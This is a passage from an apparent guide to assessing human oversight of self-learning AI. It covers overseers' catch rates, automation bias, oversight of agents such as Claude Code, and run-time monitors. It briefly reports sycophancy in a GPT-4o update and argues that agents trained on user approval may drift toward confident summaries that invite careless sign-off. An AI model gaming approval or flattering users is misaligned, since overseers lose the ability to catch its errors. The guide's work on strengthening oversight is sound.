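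Some plants have also moved in the opposite direction. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) concerns plants that relied on operators in place of automatic actions, a change that had recently become more common. For the worst accidents, the design must account for how slowly people act. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects designers to "practically eliminate" any release of radioactivity that would probably occur before measures to protect people nearby could take full effect. Such a release must be physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

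Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in chemical plants and refineries, an alarm in the ordinary control system and the operator's response to it can together count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without the alarm, and the company will tolerate one overflow in 10,000 years. With the alarm and the operator, the company can count on one overflow in 100 years at best, so it needs something else, such as a valve that closes by itself, to reduce the risk by another factor of 100.

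Even that credit assumes that the operator isn't overloaded with alarms. The guide to alarm systems from EEMUA, a British engineering users' association, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute.

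The car safety standard ISO 26262 sorts hazards by how many drivers could avoid harm. Apart from hazards that practically anyone can control, the classes are C1, where at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, C2, where at least 90 per cent could, and C3, where fewer than 90 per cent could. The class helps to set the safety requirements for the car's electronics, which range from level A to level D and are stricter when fewer drivers could avoid harm. For a fault that could kill people in an everyday driving situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C, and C3 to level D.

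A manufacturer who wants to claim C2 can test drivers, and the standard's guidance treats 20 successes out of 20 as reasonable support. That result shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that at least about 86 per cent of drivers would cope. Demonstrating 99 per cent at the same confidence would take roughly 300 drivers without a failure.

The numbers differ widely, and none of these industries calculated them for a machine that keeps changing. But all three require designers to justify relying on a human response, and none lets them rely on a person who cannot act in time. Until it had measured its caseworkers' performance, a benefits office that borrowed the process industry's limit would assume that they catch at most nine in ten wrong flags. The model would flag about 300 of every 10,000 honest applicants, and at least 30 of them would still lose a payment.

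### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other after Boeing had assumed too much about their pilots. The plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down again by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The software followed a fixed rule and was not self-learning. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and either of two sensors measured too steep an angle between the wings and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the nose down. A pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

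The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) what Boeing expected of pilots if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the problem, be able to counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, immediately relieve the force on the controls, and follow memorised procedures. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. Partly because of them, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determined how strict the design requirements were.

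Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, but it didn't simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor. In the real aircraft, a bad sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Instead of the single problem Boeing had tested, pilots in the air had to recognise several at once, and these pointed to different checklists.

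Three crews faced this failure. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain noticed after several movements that the aircraft was lowering its own nose, and he cut the power to the stabiliser motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he cut it again and flew to his destination. On the aircraft's next flight, with different pilots, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they countered only partly. The aircraft crashed, and all 189 people on board died.

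In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the cut-out switches, soon after MCAS had acted for the second time. But the aircraft was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. The flight data suggest that the motor had power again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then acted once more, and 157 people died in the crash.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", as the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Endsley, who testified to Congress on the crashes, noted that an international review for the FAA had also cited neglect of human factors. The NTSB's findings show that Boeing had tested an easier task than the one pilots would face, but not that the extra alerts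 alone explain the crashes, because the NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that design, training and the pilots' experience can all affect how people respond.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the pilots had causal power, since the switches worked, but poor epistemic access. Only one of the three crews landed safely. Three flights are far too few to estimate a rate, but one in three is well below the nine in ten drivers that a car maker needs for class C2.

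The NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to develop better ways of checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

An assessor of a self-learning system can apply this by testing overseers on the whole failure, with every message and distraction that would come with it. At the benefits office, a bad update would probably bring wrong flags, angry telephone calls, a longer queue and a manager asking why the reviews are late. One thorough test could have covered MCAS because its rule was fixed, but a self-learning system's assessor has to repeat the test whenever an update changes the mistakes that overseers must look for.

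### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person blamed after such a failure to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who had little control over the system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Her example from the nuclear industry is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators believed there was too much water in the system and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which turned a small accident into a serious one. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Newspapers reported "human error" on their front pages. A presidential commission described faults in the plant's management and design, but it also wrote that the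 accident would have been minor if people hadn't failed.

The pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, had enough time to act, but the aircraft gave them the wrong information. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. They had more than four minutes, and experts think they could have recovered easily at first.

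Elish's most recent case is harder to judge. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Volvo's built-in braking system was off whenever Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days the local police chief suggested that the driver might face charges and that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

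She was looking down before the crash, and police believed she had been watching a television show, so she bears some of the blame. But Uber had given her a task at which people predictably fail, and had removed the device that would probably have stopped the car. According to Sterz and colleagues, if an overseer and the organisation that uses the system could each have prevented a harm, both are responsible. Elish describes a division of blame that doesn't match the division of control, and this can happen even to people who made real mistakes.

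Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Elish suggests that the press blamed the computer because the harm came to light only after months of inquiry and the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. She chose her cases to explain an idea, so they can't show how often operators are blamed, but they suggest that we should expect it straight after a sudden and public accident in which somebody was visibly in charge.

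An organisation can look for a moral crumple zone before an accident happens. For each harm that the overseer's job description makes her responsible for, the assessor asks whether an alert and competent person could prevent it on an ordinary day. If not, the organisation should either give her the means to prevent it or assign the responsibility to whoever has them. At the benefits office, the file for every stopped payment will name a caseworker. But if the office keeps raising 500 flags a month and paying for 400 reviews, the manager who set those two numbers is the person who could have prevented the hurried reviews.

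## Step 4: Measure whether overseers catch the errors

Caseworkers who have the time, information and authority to clear a wrong flag may still confirm most of the wrong flags they see. The only way to find out is to give them files with known errors and count how many they catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and a job description doesn't show whether it does.

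Langer, Lazar and Baum write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments in all the settings where people oversee AI take a lot of resources. An office can save some of these resources by doing the Step 3 checks first and experimenting only with arrangements that pass. An office that accepts Green's burden of proof still has to run the experiment.

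### Monitoring as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses how overseers catch errors using signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise. At the benefits office, the signal is a wrong flag, and a caseworker's decision has four possible outcomes.

| | She clears the flag | She confirms the flag |
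|---|---|---|
| The applicant is honest (wrong flag) | Hit | Miss |
| The applicant committed fraud (right flag) | False alarm | Correct confirmation |

The catch rate is the share of wrong flags that the caseworker clears. It depends on her sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong flags from right ones) and her response bias (how much evidence of a mistake she needs before she clears a flag). A caseworker who clears every flag has a catch rate of 100 per cent but no sensitivity, so a test must also count false alarms, the right flags that she clears.

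In the standard model, each file gives the caseworker an impression of how doubtful the flag looks. This impression averages 0 for right flags and *d′* for wrong flags, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She clears a flag if the impression exceeds her cut-off, *c*. Her catch rate is therefore Φ(*d′* − *c*) and her false-alarm rate is Φ(−*c*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A test that measures both rates lets us calculate *d′* and *c*.

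The model also explains why people miss rare errors. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the overseer makes the fewest mistakes with a cut-off of

*c* = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*.

If half of the outputs are wrong, an overseer with a *d′* of 2 has a best cut-off of 1 and catches 84 per cent of the errors. If 2 per cent are wrong, her best cut-off rises to about 2.9 and she catches 17 per cent. She is just as perceptive and tries just as hard, but she catches a smaller share because when nearly every output is right, most of the odd-looking ones are right too.

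If her manager tells her that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, her best cut-off falls to about 1.8 and her catch rate rises to 58 per cent. In every 1,000 outputs, she would catch about 12 of the 20 errors and stop about 36 correct outputs.

People behave roughly like this. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A test with an unrealistically high share of errors will therefore overstate how well overseers catch errors.

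An overseer can also catch nearly every error and still be a poor one, if it rejects too much correct work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught over 99 per cent of the planted errors. But one model also rejected 58 per cent of the correct recommendations, and 96 per cent when the recommendation came with the most detailed account of how carefully somebody had supposedly checked it. The experiment doesn't measure how many errors people catch, because the overseers were programs and were always shown the evidence against each bad recommendation. Still, it gives an office that wants an AI tool to check its flags a good reason to measure the tool's false alarms.

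Signal detection scores overseers' judgments against a correct answer. An investigation can establish whether a flag was wrong, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that somebody must choose a standard of fairness (Step 6) before overseers can be right or wrong about whether a decision is unfair.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator with the tasks the machine can't handle, which the new job gives little chance to practise. Sterz and colleagues mention a related irony, that an organisation often buys a system to overcome its staff's imperfections and then appoints the same staff to oversee it.

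Zerilli and colleagues drew on Bainbridge's paper to divide the overseer's difficulties into the four discussed in the argument for withholding: capacity, attention, attitude and loss of skill. Bainbridge said little about attitude, meaning too much trust in the machine, though other researchers have studied it since. Each difficulty affects how an assessor should design a test.

An overseer who can't follow a decision step by step can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, so a test should include errors that look reasonable. Some should come late in a dull shift, because even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour.

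People watch a reliable machine less closely when they have other work to do, and they catch more failures when a machine is less reliable. The assessor should therefore test overseers during their ordinary work and after a long run of correct outputs, not when they have little else to do and have just been warned about the dangers of AI. Skills also fade without use, so an overseer who passes in her first month may fail two years later.

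### What the experiments found

People generally work better with AI than alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), has 1,955 comparisons of people with and without AI. The average benefit is 0.53 standard deviations, which puts a typical person with AI ahead of about 70 per cent of people without it.

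In both analyses, however, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The average loss was 0.23 standard deviations in 2024 and 0.35 in the follow-up, which included 171 such comparisons. The follow-up's 95 per cent interval runs from 0.18 to 0.52, so the loss may not have grown. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in decision-making, gains in creating content, and no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

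This is weaker evidence against oversight than it seems. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards for oversight, each more demanding than the last: people take over when the system fails, people detect its errors, or people and the system together do better than either alone. The meta-analyses test only the third standard, but the second is enough for a benefits office. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that when people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination usually did better than either. Caseworkers who can telephone the applicant may well do better than the AI. But results varied enormously between experiments, so no office can use the average to predict what share of errors its own staff will catch.

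Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, come closer to measuring what happens when the AI is wrong. They reanalysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. Their figures imply that its advice raised people's accuracy by about five and a half percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about five when it was wrong. People often rejected the AI's advice, whether or not it was right. They kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted a correct judgement, but accepted a correct contradiction only 34 per cent of the time.

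Radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) were far more suggestible. The 27 participants sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. All the participants saw the suggestion before choosing a category, and the ten correct suggestions at the start had given them a reason to trust the later ones.

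Discrimination is even harder for an overseer to catch. In an experiment for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The participants largely ignored the advice, according to EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's policy laboratory. They were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, but the participants' own prejudices still had an influence.

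The Commission concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right, since bias against a group rarely shows in a single application. The experiment supports adding someone who compares decisions across groups more than it supports removing the person who reads the files.

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from four Polish clinics where doctors began using an AI tool that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

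All 19 doctors were experienced, so they seem to have lost some alertness within months. But the study was observational, with no random assignment of patients to the two periods. The clinics also did many more colonoscopies after the tool arrived, so tiredness may explain part of the fall. The finding is worrying enough to justify testing overseers for loss of skill, but it can't reliably predict how much they will lose.

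### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, and people soon stop reading the requests. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 per cent of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That figure alone doesn't show that users approve without looking, because most of the requests may be harmless. To measure how many bad requests users approve, Anthropic would have to plant some.

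Users also turn off approval requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. It is unknown whether they catch more errors this way.

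Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee them. In their account, an agent's user has to pursue her own task while judging each step the agent takes, from a long, technical record that grows faster than she can read it. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as a guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Meanwhile she does less of the underlying work herself, so she loses the knowledge she would need to notice a mistake.

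Developers of learning systems often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careless approval even more likely.

The evidence for these stages is uneven. Experiments support the claims about shortcuts and misplaced trust, and the colonoscopy study gives some support to the claim about skill. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and report no case of it. The loop is still plausible, because OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was also trained partly on users' approval. A benefits office could create such a loop by accident if it retrained its model on caseworkers' confirmations instead of investigators' findings. Every wrongly flagged case that a caseworker confirmed would then enter the training data as fraud.

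Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that agents take actions instead of returning results for the user to judge, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second reply is stronger than the first, because experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which looks very much like adaptation. They also argue that better tools and explanations will not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and no interface removes the tiredness of a long session. They doubt that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody needs to watch them.

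Mitchell and colleagues propose changes for developers and employers. The software could ask the user to record her own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, group related actions into one review, and require explicit verification before a step with serious consequences. Employers could plant known errors, rotate staff, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the task without AI, and assign approvals only to people who don't benefit from them. Managers could also watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that staff may start working to satisfy the measure. They give no effect sizes for these proposals.

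### Which remedies have measured effects

The best-supported remedy is to have people judge the case before they see the AI's answer, though it doesn't do quite what an overseer might hope. Berger and colleagues calculated from their data what would happen if a person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person, also without AI advice, decided whenever they disagreed. In all ten datasets, this arrangement was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

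But it was better only because the AI was usually right. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. A second person who broke the tie rejected the AI's mistake 47 per cent of the time, because people often make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. An organisation that wants the most correct decisions should consider this arrangement, but one that needs to protect people from the AI's errors should run its own test before adopting it.

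Caseworkers in a benefits office would also find it hard to judge applications independently, because anyone who opens a file from the queue of flags already knows that the model flagged it. To hide this, the office would have to mix in applications that the model did not flag, which would take more hours but also supply some of the random checks called for in Step 1.

Explanations and training have had mixed results. Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them how confident the system is. In Berger and colleagues' data, dermatologists who received an explanation with the AI's advice did no better than those who received the advice alone.

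Limiting an overseer's choices can improve their results without improving their judgement. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI that was never wrong about which actions were unsafe left each participant with all six possible actions, or with only four, two or one. Accuracy rose only for people with a single action left, and those people felt less responsible when the drone crashed. The AI was in effect making their decisions, so the gain in accuracy came from the AI and would have disappeared if it had removed the correct action by mistake.

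Planted errors are useful mainly for measuring oversight. Airports do this by occasionally showing security staff images of weapons that aren't in the bag. Planted errors may also keep people alert by making errors less rare, as the signal detection model predicts, but an office shouldn't count on this until it has seen the effect in its own data.

There are good reasons for rotation, breaks and lighter workloads, but we lack numbers on how well they work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. That is probably a better use of limited time, but it works only while the list of weaknesses is up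 to date. The study used design workshops, so it doesn't show which approach catches more errors.

### A test for the benefits office

The office has raised its flagging score, so the model now flags 400 applications a month, as many as the five caseworkers can review. If a caseworker confirms a flag, the applicant faces an investigation. In the month before the test, investigators checked all 400 flags and found that 120 were wrong. (The error rate in Step 2 would have suggested more, but many of the honest applications in that test set came from earlier flags and were unusually hard to tell from fraud.)

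The office decides that it can tolerate 20 wrong investigations a month. If *W* is the number of wrong flags a month and *T* is the number of wrong investigations the office can tolerate, overseers must catch at least 1 − *T*/*W* of the wrong flags. With *W* = 120 and *T* = 20, that is 83 per cent.

1. The office writes down the minimum catch rate, and the most false alarms it will accept, before anyone sees a result.
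2. It collects 100 wrong flags that the current version of the model has really produced, and a second investigator confirms that each applicant was honest. Staff change the names and dates, so no real payment depends on the test.
3. It mixes these with 233 right flags, so that 30 per cent of the test files are wrong, as in ordinary work.
4. It feeds all 333 into the normal queue over a month. Reviewers from another office take 333 of the real flags, so the caseworkers still have 400 files. They know that the office is running a test, but not which files belong to it.
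5. It counts hits and false alarms, separately for each kind of error.
6. It passes the arrangement only if chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. With 100 planted errors, the caseworkers have to catch at least 90. A team whose true catch rate was only 83 per cent would manage this less than one time in twenty.

A team that catches 90 per cent of errors on average would reach that pass mark only about six times in ten, so an office that expects a close result should plant more errors.

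The caseworkers catch 60.

| Kind of wrong flag | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date income records | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| Misread question on the form | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Two households at one address | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The 95 per cent interval for the overall catch rate is about 50 to 69 per cent. At 60 per cent, 48 honest people a month would face an investigation. Even at 69 per cent, 37 would, so the safeguard fails by a clear margin.

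The caseworkers also cleared 28 of the 233 right flags, or 12 per cent. In the signal detection model, this rate and the catch rate give a *d′* of about 1.4. If the head of casework told everyone to be more suspicious of the model, they could reach a catch rate of 83 per cent, but with the same sensitivity they would also clear about 32 per cent of the right flags. They would then let about 90 fraudulent applications through each month instead of 34.

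If a second caseworker read every flag and the office cleared it when either reader objected, the share of wrong flags caught would rise from 60 to 77 per cent, calculated separately for each row of the table. That would still leave 28 wrong investigations a month, and it would double the reviewing hours. The catch rate would be 84 per cent if the two readers' misses were independent across all files, but both will struggle with the same ones.

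It is more useful to ask why nearly everyone missed the shared addresses. If the file doesn't show that a house contains two flats, even careful caseworkers will miss the error, and the office has to change what they see and then test again. It should not use the results to rank its staff, because each caseworker had only 20 of the planted errors, and one whose true catch rate is 60 per cent will usually catch anywhere from 8 to 16.

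### Testing again after an update

A locked model makes much the same mistakes from year to year unless the applications change. The office's model retrains every month, and an update can make a measured catch rate out of date. Suppose the next version still produces 120 wrong flags, but only 20 come from old income records, 40 from the misread question and 60 from shared addresses. Caseworkers who caught each kind of error at the same rate as before would now catch only 46. Wrong investigations would rise from 48 to 74 a month, although the model's error rate had not changed.

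A more accurate model can make caseworkers less likely to catch the errors that remain. If an update halves the wrong flags to 60, the required catch rate falls to 67 per cent. But caseworkers will come to expect fewer wrong flags, and if they shift their cut-off by the amount the signal detection formula gives, their catch rate drops from 60 to about 36 per cent. The office would still have 39 wrong investigations a month, only nine fewer than before the update.

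Overseers' experience also goes out of date. A caseworker who has learned over six months that the model is unreliable about lodgers and excellent about wages will keep checking lodgers after an update reverses this pattern. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that an update which made an AI more accurate could make its users' decisions worse if it introduced errors in cases where they had learned to trust it. Staff therefore need to know what has changed before they review the new version's flags.

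During the parallel running in the change plan, investigators check some of the flags that only the new version raised. Before releasing that version, the office can plant the flags that investigators found to be wrong among the caseworkers' files and measure how many the caseworkers catch.

A full test takes 167 hours of reviewing, so the office doesn't run one every month. It runs one whenever the number or mix of wrong flags changes noticeably, and at least twice a year to detect fading skills. In the other months it plants 20 wrong flags and 47 right ones, which takes about 33 hours, and orders a full test if caseworkers catch fewer than 15 of the 20. A team that catches 90 per cent would trigger a full test by chance about once in 90 months, and one whose catch rate had fallen to 50 per cent would almost always trigger it. A fall to 75 per cent would more often than not go unnoticed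 that month, so the office also adds up the monthly results for as long as the same version stays in use.

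## Step 5: Make sure the system can be stopped and replaced

Sooner or later a test or a complaint will show that something is wrong with the system, and somebody will have to stop it. Staff can respond in four ways, and the right choice depends on what has failed.

| Action | At the benefits office | When it is the right choice | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | A caseworker clears a flag | The system works, but is wrong about this case | Any fault that produces more errors of the same kind |
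| Pause the learning | The training team skips the month's retraining | The new data are bad, and the version in use still works | Everything the system has already learned |
| Return to an earlier version | The team restores the last approved version | An update introduced the fault | Any fault that the earlier version shares |
| Shut the system down | Staff select applications by hand | Nobody knows the cause, or no version is safe | The work itself, which people must now do another way |

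A wrong choice can waste a lot of time. If Microsoft had only paused Tay's learning on the second day, the chatbot would have gone on posting what it had already learned. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o helped OpenAI because an update had caused the sycophancy. But if honest applicants are misreading a new form, a benefits office gains little by restoring a version it trained before the form existed. Shutting down is the only one of the four options that doesn't depend on knowing the cause, so staff should be allowed to do it before they know what went wrong.

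### When stopping is dangerous

The benefits office can switch off its fraud model mid-afternoon without hurting anyone, but stopping a car in traffic can endanger its passengers. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 driverless taxis stopped one evening because of what police called a "system malfunction". Some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger's screen showed that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries.

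A car is safe once it has stopped out of traffic, so it must still be able to get there after a fault. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, but it can safely keep flying in a circle, an example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). Some medical treatments can't safely stop either. If an insulin pump shuts down, a patient who depends on it gets no insulin, so it is safer for the pump to return to a fixed rate that her doctor set in advance.

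Even a sensible fallback can fail if every machine needs it at once. In December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco affected 130,000 homes and businesses, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from the company's staff. The company said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). But Smart Cities Dive reported that the requests overwhelmed Waymo's staff, and Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of an intersection while others swerved around them. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back in waves.

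Suppose ten people can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour between them. That is plenty for an ordinary day with 60 requests an hour. But if a blackout makes 500 cars each send two requests an hour, 1,000 requests come in during the first hour, and 400 are still waiting at the end of it. The outage described in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also knocked out mobile networks, and more staff would not help a car that can't reach them. The assessor should ask what happens if the whole fleet stops on the same day.

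### Run-time assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, a system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

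Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a simple backup at a set limit. In Auto GCAS the complex controller was a human pilot, but it can also be software that learns. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the American standards organisation ASTM, presents this method as an alternative to assuring the complex controller at the design stage.

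The version that Hobbs and colleagues describe for a monitor that looks ahead works like this:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates where that action would leave the system a moment later.
3. It then calculates whether the backup, starting from there, could still keep the system within its limit.
4. If the backup could, the action goes ahead unchanged. If not, the backup takes over immediately.
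5. The backup stays in control until the system meets a condition for handing back. Auto GCAS hands back once the aircraft is clear of the ground, while other designs wait until a person has looked into the fault.

The backup has to take over before the system reaches the limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the backup can always recover, and the switch happens at the edge of that region.

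For a car heading for a wall, the edge is easy to calculate. A car moving at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car travels two metres between checks. The monitor therefore applies the brakes if another two metres would bring the car closer than 25 metres to the wall. Because the monitor applied the same rule at the previous check, the car is still at least 25 metres away when it starts braking, so it stops in time.

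This argument holds however the main controller chooses its actions, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes. This is a large advantage for a self-learning system, whose main controller may change every month or every minute. However, the monitor must have the right stopping distance. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a monitor still set for 25 will brake too late to keep it from hitting the wall.

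*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes how the 2021 standard took shape. One of its examples is an autopilot for small aircraft that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a monitor switches to a recovery function, and the pilot is a second backup who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. Another example is an experimental aircraft with a neural network that learns how the real aircraft differs from the designers' model of it. Its backup is a human safety pilot. These examples show that the design is workable, but they don't include accident rates.

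The method also has drawbacks. The monitor and the backup must meet the standard of assurance that the complex part would otherwise have needed. They also add components that can fail or that attackers can target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job. Even when run-time assurance is used, they want some evidence that the main controller is safe.

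### When a barrier can replace a person

An automatic barrier may stand in for an overseer who is too slow if three things are true:

- People can state the limit as something measurable, such as a distance, a dose or a sum of money.
- The monitor can sense that the system is about to cross the limit, and can do so in time.
- The backup can cope from every state in which it might have to take over.

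The last two have to hold everywhere the system operates. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that where either is missing, the designer must add a monitor or a backup, or forbid using the system there.

The driver in Step 3 was too slow to correct a car that drifted towards oncoming traffic. The limit here is the centre line, which is easy to state but harder to sense. If the monitor relies on the same camera software that mistook a strip of tar for a lane marking, it will make the same mistake, so it needs a separate source, such as a precise map and the car's measured position. The backup must also be able to steer the car back into its lane on a bend and in the rain. If the manufacturer can show all this, the barrier may replace the driver for this error, though she may still be needed for others.

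A monitor with a faulty sensor can cause the accident it should prevent. Boeing's MCAS pushed the nose down because of one bad reading. The designers of Auto GCAS added checks so that a failed navigation unit would not make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Barriers that act too often also fail, because people switch them off. One test pilot predicted that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

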